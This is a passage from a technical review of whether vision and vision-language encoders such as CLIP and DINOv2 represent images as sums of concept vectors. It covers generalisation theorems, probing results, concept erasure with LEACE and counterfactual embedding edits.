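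The accuracies fit this explanation. Switching the large CLIP model from sums to separate scoring raises its attribute accuracy on MIT-States from 18.4% to 20.6%, while its object accuracy stays at about 44%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rises from 8.6% to 12.0%, but accuracy on seen pairs falls from 31.2% to 25.2%.

Vaish and colleagues also test "intrinsic primitives", each of which is the average position, on the curved surface itself, of all photographs with a given label. These do about as well as the tangent vectors on most datasets. Comparing a photograph with these averages works whenever photographs with the same label lie close together, whether or not attribute and object vectors can be added to reconstruct an embedding. The high scores therefore support the claim about classification but leave the claim about reconstruction open.

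UT-Zappos is the exception, with sums beating separate scoring for every encoder (16.4% against 8.0% for the large CLIP). Vaish and colleagues attribute this to the low variance of the shoe embeddings, which all lie close to their mean. *Not Only Text* reports that the average angle to the mean in CLIP is 28 degrees for UT-Zappos and 45 degrees for MIT-States. To test their explanation, Vaish and colleagues whitened the embeddings, which increased the variance. The intrinsic primitives then did better than the sums for all five encoders (22.8% against 16.7% for the large CLIP), but the separate tangent vectors still did worse.

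They call this causal evidence that low variance was to blame, but whitening also makes all directions equally important, which can bring out a material that was a minor direction before. Scaling all tangent vectors by the same factor would raise the variance just as much without changing any cosine between them. The experiment therefore points to the balance between directions at least as much as to the overall variance.

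They also use mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, as evidence that attribute and object vectors contain separate information. On MIT-States, it is far lower between the attribute and object vectors than between either of them and the pair. But the attribute-object value is 13.0 for all five encoders, which differ in architecture, training and geometry. It most likely reflects which labels occur together in the dataset, in which case it can't show how well any particular encoder separates attributes from objects.

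For hyperbolic encoders, the choice of geometry matters a lot. *Not Only Text* reports that sums of MERU's image vectors reach a harmonic mean of 16.0% on UT-Zappos and 13.7% on MIT-States when the averaging accounts for the curvature of the space, but only 5.1% and 9.1% when the space is treated as flat.

### Concept vectors in DINOv2

DINOv2 learned from images alone, so its results help test whether concept vectors require training on language. On MIT-States it scores 8.2% with separate vectors, below the large CLIP but above the base CLIP. On VAW-CZSL it scores 2.1%, the highest of the five encoders, compared with 1.8% for the large CLIP. It also beats the large CLIP there on object accuracy (30.9% vs. 26.0%) and attribute accuracy (8.1% vs. 6.7%).

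Results on Clothing16K are very different, at 33.7% for DINOv2 and 92.2% for CLIP. DINOv2 correctly identifies the garment in 80% of photographs but the attribute in only 32%. Insofar as these attributes are colours, this agrees with the signs from multi-object scenes that colour is a minor direction in DINO-type embeddings.

Language may have influenced these results in another way. Vaish and colleagues connect DINOv2 to CLIP's text encoder with a method called Talk2DINO. According to one appendix, it builds the image vector from DINOv2's patch embeddings and gives more weight to patches that match a text query. But according to another appendix, the main analysis uses DINOv2's native embeddings. If the text-guided weighting was also used for the main results, the text encoder affected how much each part of a photograph contributed to its vector.

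The weights for whole photographs also depend on captions, but this is not a concern because removing them barely changes DINOv2's score, which goes from 8.2% to 8.0% on MIT-States and rises slightly on VAW-CZSL. The whitened R² from the single-object study by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh is cleaner evidence on DINO-type encoders because it measures reconstruction directly. DINO models scored higher than the untrained network on this measure but did not exceed 0.6, which suggests that sums of concept vectors do capture part of the embedding, but not all of it.

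DINOv2's vector for "water bird", like the vector for "boat", probably contains a good deal of water. Vaish and colleagues classified photographs from the biased Waterbirds dataset using only the vectors for water bird and land bird, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. For the large CLIP, this raised worst-case accuracy from 48.8% with captions to 85.7%. DINOv2's worst-case accuracy rose only from 42.4% to 48.0%, although its average accuracy rose from 69.1% to 85.5%. The gap between its average and its worst case grew from 27 to 38 percentage points.

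## Additive structure and generalisation to unseen combinations

No training set contains every combination of concepts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Even "melted apple", which is easy to picture, is rare or missing. Additive concept vectors would help an encoder generalise to missing combinations. If changing red to blue shifts the embedding by the same vector for every shape, a classifier that learned colours from cubes and spheres can also work on cylinders, provided the vector for "cylinder" doesn't interfere with its colour scores.

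CLIP's training encourages this. Captions usually mention only part of a picture, so the embedding of "a photo of a cat" has to match images of cats on sofas and cats on people's laps. In effect, it is a single linear classifier for cats in all surroundings. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), who introduced the whitened R², show that under strict conditions such classifiers can work on every combination of concepts only if each embedding is a sum of concept vectors and the vectors of different concepts are at right angles.

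### Three requirements

The theorem concerns a fixed encoder with one embedding for each combination of k concepts. Someone trains a linear classifier for each concept on some of the combinations and then applies it to all of them. The paper makes three demands:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is a region of the embedding space where the classifiers jointly predict it.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
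- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every picture.

Transferability already implies divisibility. Stability is a much stronger requirement than correctness. If one classifier assigns a 90% probability to a picture showing a cat, a classifier trained on another permitted set must also assign 90%, and assigning 80% would violate stability.

The theorem holds for two definitions of a permitted set. The first allows any set with one more than half of all combinations. The second allows any set of one combination and its k neighbours, each of which differs from it in a single concept. With two colours and two shapes, both allow any three of the four combinations.

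If all three requirements hold, every concept has two values, and the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss (the usual training method), then the embeddings are exact sums of concept vectors, and the step from red to blue is perpendicular to the step from cube to sphere. With two concepts, the four embeddings lie at the corners of a rectangle, and with three, the eight embeddings lie at the corners of a box.

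### Why the embeddings form a rectangle

The proof uses the known result that, when a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent turns it towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from both classes. This boundary bisects, at a right angle, the shortest line segment between the convex hulls of the two classes, where a class's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its members. By convention, the scores at the two ends of the segment are +1 and −1.

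If the training set is a red cube, a red sphere and a blue cube, with red labelled +1 and blue −1, the blue cube is the only blue object. The shortest line between the two colour classes must therefore end there, so the blue cube's colour score is exactly −1. Each of the four combinations is the only one of its colour in some permitted training set, and stability means the colour classifier is the same for all these sets. Both red objects therefore score +1 and both blue objects score −1, so colour scores don't depend on shape. By the same reasoning, shape scores don't depend on colour.

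It remains to find the other end of the line. From the blue cube, the line leads to some point P between the red cube and the red sphere. In the training set where the red cube is the only red object, the line leads to it from some point Q between the blue cube and the blue sphere. Because the classifier is the same, the two lines have the same length and direction:

P − blue cube = red cube − Q

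The shape score is +1 for cubes, which is the highest score, so the step from the blue cube to P cannot raise it and the step from Q to the red cube cannot lower it. Since these are the same step, the shape score doesn't change, which is only possible if P is the red cube and Q is the blue cube.

The colour classifier therefore determines the vector from blue cube to red cube, and by the same argument the vector from blue sphere to red sphere is identical, so the embeddings are additive. This vector also leaves the shape score unchanged, so it is perpendicular to the shape classifier's weights, which point along the vector from sphere to cube.

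Additivity without right angles is not enough, as a small example shows:

| | cube | sphere |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| blue | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

These embeddings are exactly additive, with an R² of 1. Yet a maximum-margin colour classifier trained on all of them except the blue sphere misclassifies the blue sphere as red. The shortest line between the red and blue training examples joins the two cubes, so the boundary lies where the first coordinate is 0.5. The sum of the two coordinates would separate the colours correctly, since it is 0 for both red objects and 1 for both blue ones, but ordinary training on these three objects doesn't find that classifier. If the colour and shape steps are at right angles, ordinary training does find a classifier that labels the blue sphere correctly. The 2026 paper also proves the converse, that embeddings that are exactly additive and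 orthogonal satisfy all three requirements under the same conditions.

### Limits of the theorem

The proof covers only concepts with two values. For concepts with more values, such as eight colours or 68 animals, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh test what they call the natural extension of the result but do not prove it. The theorem also assumes a linear classifier, but it can cover a nonlinear one if we count the classifier's early layers as part of the encoder. It then describes the output of the last of those layers, not the embedding that CLIP or DINOv2 produces.

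The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the classifiers are retrained. In practice, the encoder learns from one incomplete dataset, and the proof does not show that this training leads to a rectangle. The theorem gives a property that a perfectly generalising encoder would have, which is a reason to look for additivity, but it does not explain how additivity arises.

Exact stability is the most restrictive condition. Without it, classifiers can be perfect even if the embeddings aren't additive, as the constructed three-dimensional examples showed. The decision boundaries of such classifiers may pass extremely close to some embeddings and may move when the classifiers are retrained. The theorem doesn't cover approximate stability, so it doesn't imply that an encoder with an R² of 0.5 generalises better than one with 0.4, which has to be tested empirically.

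The theorem also doesn't address scenes with several objects, since a list of concept values doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. Treating "colour of the left object" and "colour of the right object" as separate concepts would make the theorem apply to position-specific concept vectors, which are also the ones that fit CLIP's image embeddings well.

### How many dimensions are needed

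Embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. To see why, keep two values of each concept. The classifier for a concept then divides the space with one flat boundary, and k boundaries have to create 2^k regions, one for each combination. In d dimensions, they create at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from k. This is less than 2^k whenever d is smaller than k. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations.

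A simple construction reaches the bound. Each concept has its own axis, with its values numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a picture has coordinate c on an axis, the classifier's score for value j is 2jc − j². This equals c² − (j − c)², which is highest when j = c. Eight colours and three shapes therefore need only two dimensions, although additive vectors for them can span up to ten.

Using so few dimensions leaves the scores for neighbouring values close together. Giving every correct value the same high score and every wrong value the same low score takes at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each. A hundred concepts with ten values each would need at least 901, more than the 512 of a common CLIP model, whereas the weaker bound is only 100. In synthetic experiments, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh came close to k dimensions with the standard cross-entropy loss, but needed about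 2k with a version applied to each value separately. Restricting the embeddings to a sphere added about one dimension.

### A survey of trained encoders

The 2026 paper compares this ideal with more than two dozen encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. The researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each of three image sets and tested them on unseen combinations. In all three sets, encoders with a higher whitened R² were more accurate. An untrained network had a low R² and low accuracy. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the share of combinations used for training, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

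In some of these tests, the "unseen" combinations are new only as a whole. The dSprites set has six concepts and 180,000 combinations, and the probes trained on a random tenth of them (18,000). Any three concept values, such as one orientation and two coordinates, occur together in at least 180 combinations, so the training set almost certainly includes some of these. PUG-Animal, with 64 backgrounds and 68 animals, is a harder test. Each animal appears against each background in only nine combinations, so about 39% of these pairs (0.9⁹) should be missing from the training set.

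The average absolute cosine between vectors of different concepts (0 means a right angle) was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained network. Training therefore seems to bring the vectors closer to the predicted geometry.

But random vectors are even closer to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)) in d dimensions, or 0.035 for 512 dimensions. The trained encoders' values match those of random vectors in 44 to 79 dimensions, and the untrained network's value matches that of random vectors in about six dimensions. Training may therefore reduce the cosines by spreading the embeddings over more dimensions, without any specific pressure to separate colour from shape.

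### Does additivity cause the better generalisation?

The correlation fits the theory, but it would also appear if some encoders simply represented the concepts more clearly than others. If an encoder barely responds to orientation, its orientation probe will be inaccurate even on familiar combinations, and its whitened R² will be low too, as in the earlier example with a noisy second concept. The correlation could therefore appear even if new combinations were no harder than familiar ones.

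Both measurements also depend on the same probes. One axis shows the probes' accuracy and the other shows R² computed in the directions they define, so a poorly trained probe can lower both. Many of the encoders are closely related, some differing only in size or image resolution, so the two dozen points provide less independent evidence than two dozen unrelated encoders would.

A more specific test would relate R² to the drop in accuracy between seen and unseen combinations. The theory predicts a smaller drop for additive encoders, whereas clearer concepts would raise accuracy on both. An even better test would change an encoder's additivity while keeping its concepts equally clear. R² is a useful predictor of accuracy on unseen combinations, but without such evidence, the survey doesn't establish that additivity is the cause.

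### Varying the training data

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) did intervene, but on the training data rather than the embeddings. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to identify the values of two concepts in each picture. Each concept had n values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. They tested the network on the remaining n(n − k) combinations. Position, background and other properties varied freely.

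With three values per concept and two combinations per value, accuracy was near 100% on the training combinations but often much lower on the others. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 percentage points, to below the 33% expected from guessing. A network can do worse than chance because each colour appears with two of the three digits in training and only with the third in the test. For example, it can learn that red rules out a 7, and then every red digit in the test is a 7.

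More pictures of the same combinations helped little. The drop remained at 60 to 80% when training sets grew fourfold (from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures for two of the image sets). This comparison is of limited use because each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a cube and every cube is red, more pictures cannot show which label refers to the colour. A fairer test used photographs of real objects with two combinations per value, and more pictures of the same combinations did not help there either.

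Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. On the coloured digits, with ten digits and ten colours, the network was right on 66.0% of unseen combinations after training on 40% of all combinations, and on 95.1% after training on 80%. Both training sets had 60,000 pictures. A vision transformer improved similarly, from 71.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy also rose with the number of values per concept, even when k was fixed and the network therefore saw a smaller share of the combinations.

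Additive structure appeared only when training included a large share of the possible combinations. With under 10% of combinations in training, even a probe trained on all combinations could not read the concepts reliably. Between 25% and 75%, such probes became nearly perfect, but the network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, R² exceeded 0.8, vectors of different concepts were nearly perpendicular, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% for most image sets. Probes can therefore read a concept almost perfectly even when training includes too few combinations for its vectors to be additive.

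These experiments are good evidence that diverse data causes both additivity and generalisation, but weaker evidence about whether one produces the other. R² was computed over all combinations, so as the training share grew, it included more combinations the network had been trained on. Computing R² on the unseen combinations alone would avoid this confound. The networks were also trained with a label for each concept in every picture, which DINOv2 never gets and CLIP gets only in part.

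The 2025 paper also proves that, if embeddings are additive and each of two concepts has n values, two combinations per value are enough to build classifiers that work on all n² combinations, as long as the vectors of the two concepts are linearly independent. With eight colours and eight shapes, that is 16 combinations out of 64. The proof treats the combinations as 2n independent equations for 2n unknown vectors. One of the equations actually follows from the others, but the result still holds because the vectors of each concept must add up to zero, which supplies the missing condition. This construction solves for the concept vectors first, so it also works on the slanted example, where ordinary training fails.

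The researchers applied the construction to pretrained encoders. In every image set, the best encoder classified at least one concept with over 90% accuracy on new combinations, but no encoder did so for all concepts. CLIP was best at colour and DINOv2 at shape, size and orientation, which fits the other evidence that colour is a minor direction in DINO-type embeddings.

With ordinary probes instead, the pretrained encoders beat the ResNet trained from scratch but still needed diverse examples. On a set of irregular coloured shapes, raising the share of combinations in training from 25% to 93% improved linear probes from 61% to 76% for CLIP and from 68% to 86% for DINOv2. Small neural networks in place of the linear probes reached 84% and 95%. So part of the apparent failure to generalise arises because a linear probe cannot extract some of the information well, even when trained on nearly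 all combinations.

### One vector for each object

An encoder could also give each object its own slot, as Slot Attention does, instead of adding the objects' representations together. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether this helps with new combinations. They rendered scenes of three to six objects in three styles and reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. The number of remaining objects used for training roughly halved from the easy set to the medium set, and again from the medium set to the hard set. They then trained a transformer to answer questions about the scenes from a frozen encoder's output.

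They compared DINOv2 with DINOSAURv2, which compresses DINOv2's output into seven slots. DINOv2 contributed its 256 patch vectors here, not its single embedding, so the study compares slots with patches and doesn't test sums of objects directly. The accuracies on scenes with unseen objects, in percent for easy / medium / hard training sets, were:

| Scenes | Patches, small transformer | Slots, small transformer | Patches, larger transformer | Slots, larger transformer |
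|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 69.5 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 76.5 / 71.1 / 55.6 | 85.4 / 70.3 / 55.4 | 82.5 / 73.3 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 60.9 / 57.0 / 49.7 | 60.6 / 58.6 / 50.9 | 68.1 / 63.0 / 51.7 | 64.6 / 60.8 / 52.1 |
| MOVi-C | 57.5 / 53.6 / 51.4 | 58.5 / 54.7 / 53.0 | 60.0 / 56.0 / 54.0 | 59.2 / 55.6 / 54.0 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, diversity or computing power is limited. The table supports this conclusion for the small transformer, most clearly on CLEVRTex. With the larger one, slots score lower on all the easy sets and at most 0.4 points higher on the hard ones. The researchers also trained the slot models on images from each dataset but left DINOv2 unchanged, which gave the slot models an advantage unrelated to slots. The number of vectors alone doesn't explain the gains, because grouping the patches into seven clusters lowered accuracy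 in every case.

Slots separate objects from one another, but the test also requires recognising a familiar shape in an unfamiliar material, so each slot must also represent concepts such as shape and material separately. Separating these concepts may still not be enough for a model to generalise to unseen combinations. Kapl and colleagues gave the transformer the true properties of every object instead of an encoder's output. It answered questions about familiar objects almost perfectly, but its accuracy on unseen objects still dropped notably when the training set contained few combinations.

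## Removing components and reading what remains

If a scene's embedding is a sum of object vectors, subtracting those vectors should also remove whatever lets a probe recognise the objects. Uselis and colleagues tested this. For a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, they computed two residuals:

f(x) − u(red) − u(cube) − u(blue) − u(sphere)

f(x) − u(red cube) − u(blue sphere)

The researchers subtracted the vectors of each scene's concepts from its embedding and, in a separate test, the vectors of its objects. They then trained new linear probes on the residuals, since an old probe might fail just because the embeddings had moved, even if the information was still in them. As a control, they repeated everything with permuted labels, subtracting the vectors of the wrong concepts or objects from each scene.

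Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy for concepts, then for objects. The numbers come from the table in the paper's main text.

| Encoder and scenes | Nothing removed | Concepts | Objects | Wrong concepts | Wrong objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| Untrained, images | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.06 / 0.66 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
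| CLIP, captions | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.99 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.94 / 0.60 | 0.02 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.93 |

Removing concepts from CLIP's image embeddings cuts concept accuracy from 0.94 to 0.05 but leaves object accuracy at 0.85. Removing objects destroys both. The images are presumably from PUG:SPARE, although an appendix table for that set has different values in some cells. In that table, CLIP's object accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.73 when concepts are removed, but the overall pattern is the same.

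DINOv2 appears only in the appendix, which gives these results for vectors that ignore position:

| Encoder and scenes | Nothing removed | Concepts | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, PUG:SPARE | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| DINOv2, CLEVR | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.20 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.01 |
| DINOv2, CLEVR-2D | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.03 |
| CLIP, CLEVR | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.01 |
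| CLIP, CLEVR-2D | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.08 |

Guessing scores almost as high as the concept accuracies of 0.18 to 0.32 on CLEVR and CLEVR-2D, so these accuracies are little evidence that the concepts were only partly removed. A probe that always ranks the answers in the same order gets both colours right in 3 of 64 cases and both shapes right in 3 of 9, an average of 19%. The same calculation gives about 3% on PUG:SPARE, which has more animals and no shared properties.

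Removing the object vectors eliminates object recognition as completely in the untrained network as in CLIP, and it would do the same for almost any set of embeddings. This result is therefore weak evidence for Uselis and colleagues' conclusion that the object vectors are responsible for object recognition, which would explain why probes can recover objects from CLIP's embeddings.

### Why the probes had to fail

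Take a complete grid of scenes, such as the 576 in CLEVR, and write f(a, b) for the embedding of the scene with object a first and object b second. With f̄ for the overall mean and position-specific vectors u₁ and u₂, the residual is

r(a, b) = f(a, b) − f̄ − u₁(a) − u₂(b).

Now average the residuals of all scenes that have a red cube first. The average of f(red cube, b) over b is f̄ + u₁(red cube), because that is how the averaging method defines u₁. The average of u₂(b) is zero because the vectors are centred. So the average residual is

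f̄ + u₁(red cube) − f̄ − u₁(red cube) − 0 = 0.

The same holds for every other object and for the second position. Nothing in this calculation depends on the encoder.

A linear probe gives object j the score w_j · r + c_j. Since r averages to zero over the scenes with a red cube, and also over the scenes with a blue sphere, the average score is c_j in both cases. On average, then, an object's score is no higher in scenes that contain it.

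*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that if all classes have the same mean embedding, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem covers any loss that is convex in the scores, including the cross-entropy loss that trains these probes. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average scores. Because the class means are equal, a linear probe's average scores are the same constants c for every class, so the probe does no better than a predictor that always outputs c. For cross-entropy, the paper also proves the converse, that the class means must be equal if no linear predictor beats a constant.

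The theorem assumes one label per example, but it also applies to these two-object scenes because the mean residual for each object is still zero. The probes' training target gives half the weight to each object, or all of it to an object that the scene lists twice. This is equivalent to entering each scene twice at half weight, once under each of its objects.

The other results follow from this one. The mean residual for red is an average of the means for red objects, so removing objects must also remove concepts. Subtracting position-specific concept vectors makes the mean residual zero for every concept value by the same calculation, so concept accuracy must collapse.

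With vectors that ignore position, the guarantee is approximate. On CLEVR, if the embeddings were perfectly additive, subtracting plain object averages would leave 1/47 of each object's average vector in its class mean. With the eight colours and twelve animals that Koishigarina and colleagues list for PUG:SPARE, the missing combinations would leave about

0.12 u(red) + 0.08 u(zebra)

in the mean for a red zebra. Estimating the vectors by linear regression would make the guarantee exact despite the gaps, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the labels in any dataset. *LEACE* proves that, when the labels are known, subtracting this fit is the smallest change to the embeddings that achieves this.

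The collapse depends little on additivity, since it can occur even when the embeddings are random. If each of the 576 CLEVR scenes were assigned a random vector with 512 entries, a linear probe could almost certainly learn to name both objects in every scene it was trained on, because there are so many entries for so few scenes. After the position-specific averages are subtracted, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on those scenes.

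### Would testing on new scenes help?

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to a common privacy check, which is to erase a sensitive attribute from embeddings and then confirm that a linear probe can no longer find it. They point out that the probe fails by construction on the data used to fit the eraser, so its failure there is no evidence about new data.

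Uselis and colleagues don't say whether they tested their probes on scenes held out from training. If each CLEVR scene has a single picture, one result hints that they either did so or stopped training early. The base version of DINOv2 outputs 768 numbers, enough for a linear probe to fit any labels on 576 scenes perfectly, yet the probe's object accuracy was 0.92.

Holding out some scenes for testing wouldn't solve the problem if the object vectors were still computed from all scenes. The residuals of scenes containing the red cube sum to zero over the whole set, so if they sum to a vector v in the training scenes, they must sum to −v in the test scenes. Whatever the probe learns from v then points the wrong way in the test.

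A better experiment would subtract vectors computed from other pictures, such as pictures of single objects. If this removed the objects from two-object scenes, it would be a finding about the encoder, because no algebraic identity guarantees that those vectors match the scene averages. Uselis and colleagues report removal only with vectors averaged over scenes like the ones they subtract from.

A probe can retain slight accuracy even when the class means are equal, because the theorem limits the probe's loss, while the reported accuracy depends on how the probe ranks the objects. He and colleagues note that a fully trained probe outputs a constant in this case, but some linear scores can still rank examples better than chance. This may be why CLIP's object accuracy on CLEVR-2D is 0.08 after the object components are removed, when guessing would give about 0.005.

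### The permuted vectors add information

The permuted-label control seems to rule out an artefact, since subtracting the wrong vectors does little harm. It helps in several cases. For example, the untrained network's object accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.88 on images and from 0.60 to 0.93 on captions.

The reason is that the permutation is the same for all scenes. If it pairs the red zebra with the blue lion, every scene with a red zebra loses the blue lion's vector. The red zebra's contribution to its scenes changes from u(red zebra) to

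u(red zebra) − u(blue lion),

which identifies the red zebra just as reliably. On average over all permutations, the squared length of this difference is twice that of the original vector, because the object vectors add up to zero. The control therefore strengthens the signal that the probe looks for, whereas the correct subtraction cancels it. Concept accuracy tends to suffer slightly, falling from 0.94 to 0.86 for CLIP's images, probably because different red animals lose unrelated vectors and so have less in common.

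The control shows that shifting embeddings by vectors of this size doesn't make them unreadable. But it is a weak comparison, since the shift depends on the labels. Drawing new wrong objects for each scene would avoid this, because the subtraction would then add noise of a similar size that is unrelated to the scene's contents.

*LEACE* uses this more neutral kind of control. In one experiment, it removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models, and compared this with removing equally many random directions. Removing the part-of-speech information raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The experiment measures how well the model predicts text, which the erasure does not determine in advance.

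### What a single linear probe misses

Information can also remain in the residuals when a probe performs at chance. In the earlier example with four pictures, removing the colour and shape vectors leaves residuals of (0, 0.5) for the red cube and the blue sphere and (0, −0.5) for the blue cube and the red sphere. The red objects average (0, 0), as do the blue ones, so no linear probe can learn colour from these four residuals. Among the cubes, however, the second coordinate is 0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue, and the signs are reversed for the spheres, so anyone who knows the shape can work out the colour.

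He and colleagues found that this happens in real encoders. They embedded CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with facial attributes, using CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. For 85 pairs of attributes, they erased one attribute with LEACE and gave a classifier the true value of the other. In all four encoders, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among photographs that shared the other one. The researchers used both linear classifiers and small neural networks, and tested them on people whose photographs were not used to fit the eraser.

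The residual of a two-object scene might work the same way. Removing the object vectors leaves the interaction between the two objects, plus any variation the labels don't cover. A probe trained only on scenes with a blue lion on the right might still identify the animal on the left. Uselis and colleagues trained each probe on all scenes together, so their results don't show whether it can.

### What remains when the concepts are gone

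The object accuracy after removing concepts is the one result that the calculation doesn't settle in advance. Making the mean residual zero for red and for zebra doesn't make it zero for the red zebra. On a complete grid, the red zebra's mean residual is

u(red zebra) − u(red) − u(zebra),

which is the interaction between its colour and its species. If level two of the hypothesis held exactly, this would be zero for every object, and object accuracy would collapse together with concept accuracy. It stays at 0.85 for CLIP's images and 0.99 for its captions, so the object vectors contain something that the sums of their concept vectors lack.

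How convincing this result is depends on the number of scenes. On CLEVR, random vectors would also pass if the researchers tested the probes on the scenes used to train them, since the probes could memorise the objects from whatever remained. PUG:SPARE has 7,392 scenes, far too many for a linear probe on 512 numbers to memorise reliably, so its results are more convincing. DINOv2 also keeps most of its object accuracy on PUG:SPARE, with 0.79 before the removal and 0.62 after.

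The accuracies don't measure how large the interaction is. The interaction makes up only about 8% of the variance among CLIP's caption embeddings, according to the earlier comparison of R² values, but the probe can use it to find both objects in 99% of captions. Object accuracy can therefore be high after the removal even when concept sums fit most of the embedding.

Training isn't necessary for this interaction in images. Removing the concepts lowers the untrained network's object accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.66. This is probably because colour already multiplies the animal's silhouette in the pixels.

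For captions, the untrained network's object accuracy falls much further, from 0.60 to 0.26, while CLIP's barely changes. With position-specific vectors, the untrained network's accuracy is 0.43 (reported in the appendix), still far below CLIP's 0.99. CLIP's text encoder has apparently learned to combine an adjective with its noun in a way that a linear probe can read but the sum of the two concept vectors doesn't capture.

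## Exchanging an object vector to make a counterfactual embedding

After subtracting one object's vector from a scene's embedding, one can add the vector of a different object. If embeddings are sums of object vectors, the result should be close to the embedding of a real picture with the new object in it. Uselis and colleagues tested this by changing one property of one object. For a scene s = (o₁, o₂) and a new object o₁′, the edited embedding is

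z = f(s) − u(o₁) + u(o₁′),

where f(s) is the embedding of the scene's picture. To turn a red cube beside a blue sphere into a green cube beside a blue sphere, one subtracts the red cube's vector and adds the green cube's. The result is a counterfactual embedding, because it should match the scene as it would be with one object changed.

### Where the error comes from

Write r(s) for the residual of the original scene, so that

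f(s) = f̄ + u(o₁) + u(o₂) + r(s).

The edit replaces u(o₁) with u(o₁′) and leaves everything else alone. The target scene t = (o₁′, o₂) has its own residual r(t), and its real embedding is f̄ + u(o₁′) + u(o₂) + r(t). Subtracting this from z gives

z − f(t) = r(s) − r(t).

So the edited embedding keeps the old scene's residual instead of having the new scene's. This is true of any encoder and any choice of object vectors, because the residual is defined as whatever the sum of the object vectors leaves out.

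The earlier four-picture example shows the same thing, with colour and shape in place of the two objects. The red cube is at (3, 1). Exchanging the cube vector for the sphere vector adds (0, 3), which gives (3, 4), but the red sphere is at (3, 3). The error of (0, 1) is the red cube's residual, (0, 0.5), minus the red sphere's, (0, −0.5).

If the two residuals are unrelated and similar in size, the edit's squared error is about twice that of a sum of object vectors. If they are alike, they mostly cancel, and the edit can be more accurate than the sum. The parallelogram test of Xie and colleagues has the same kind of error but with four residuals, because it uses the difference between two individual scenes, while the edit uses the difference between two averages.

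In the retrieval test, the edit succeeds if z is closer to f(t) than to the embedding of any competing scene c. With e = r(s) − r(t), this means

e · [f(c) − f(t)] < ½ ‖f(c) − f(t)‖².

Only the part of the error that points towards the competitor matters, and it must be less than half the distance to it. The original scene is a special competitor because the edit starts there. For c = s, the condition becomes

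‖r(s) − r(t)‖ < ‖u(o₁′) − u(o₁)‖,

so the difference between the residuals has to be shorter than the step that the edit makes. These formulas use straight-line distance, while Uselis and colleagues use cosine similarity. The two give the same ranking if all candidate embeddings have the same length.

### Results

The table shows how often the edit succeeded. The three values in each cell are for vectors that ignore position, position-specific vectors, and vectors from single-object pictures. "Shared" means that the scene's two objects have a colour or shape (or, in captions, an adjective or noun) in common. Base CLIP is ViT-B/32 and large CLIP is ViT-L/14.

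| Encoder and scenes | Retrieval, nothing shared | Retrieval, shared | Probing, nothing shared | Probing, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP base, captions | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.23 |
| CLIP base, CLEVR | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.78 / 0.25 |
| CLIP large, CLEVR | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.10 / 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.28 |
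| DINOv2, CLEVR | 0.89 / 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.30 / 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.29 |
| CLIP base, CLEVR-2D | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.67 / 0.26 |
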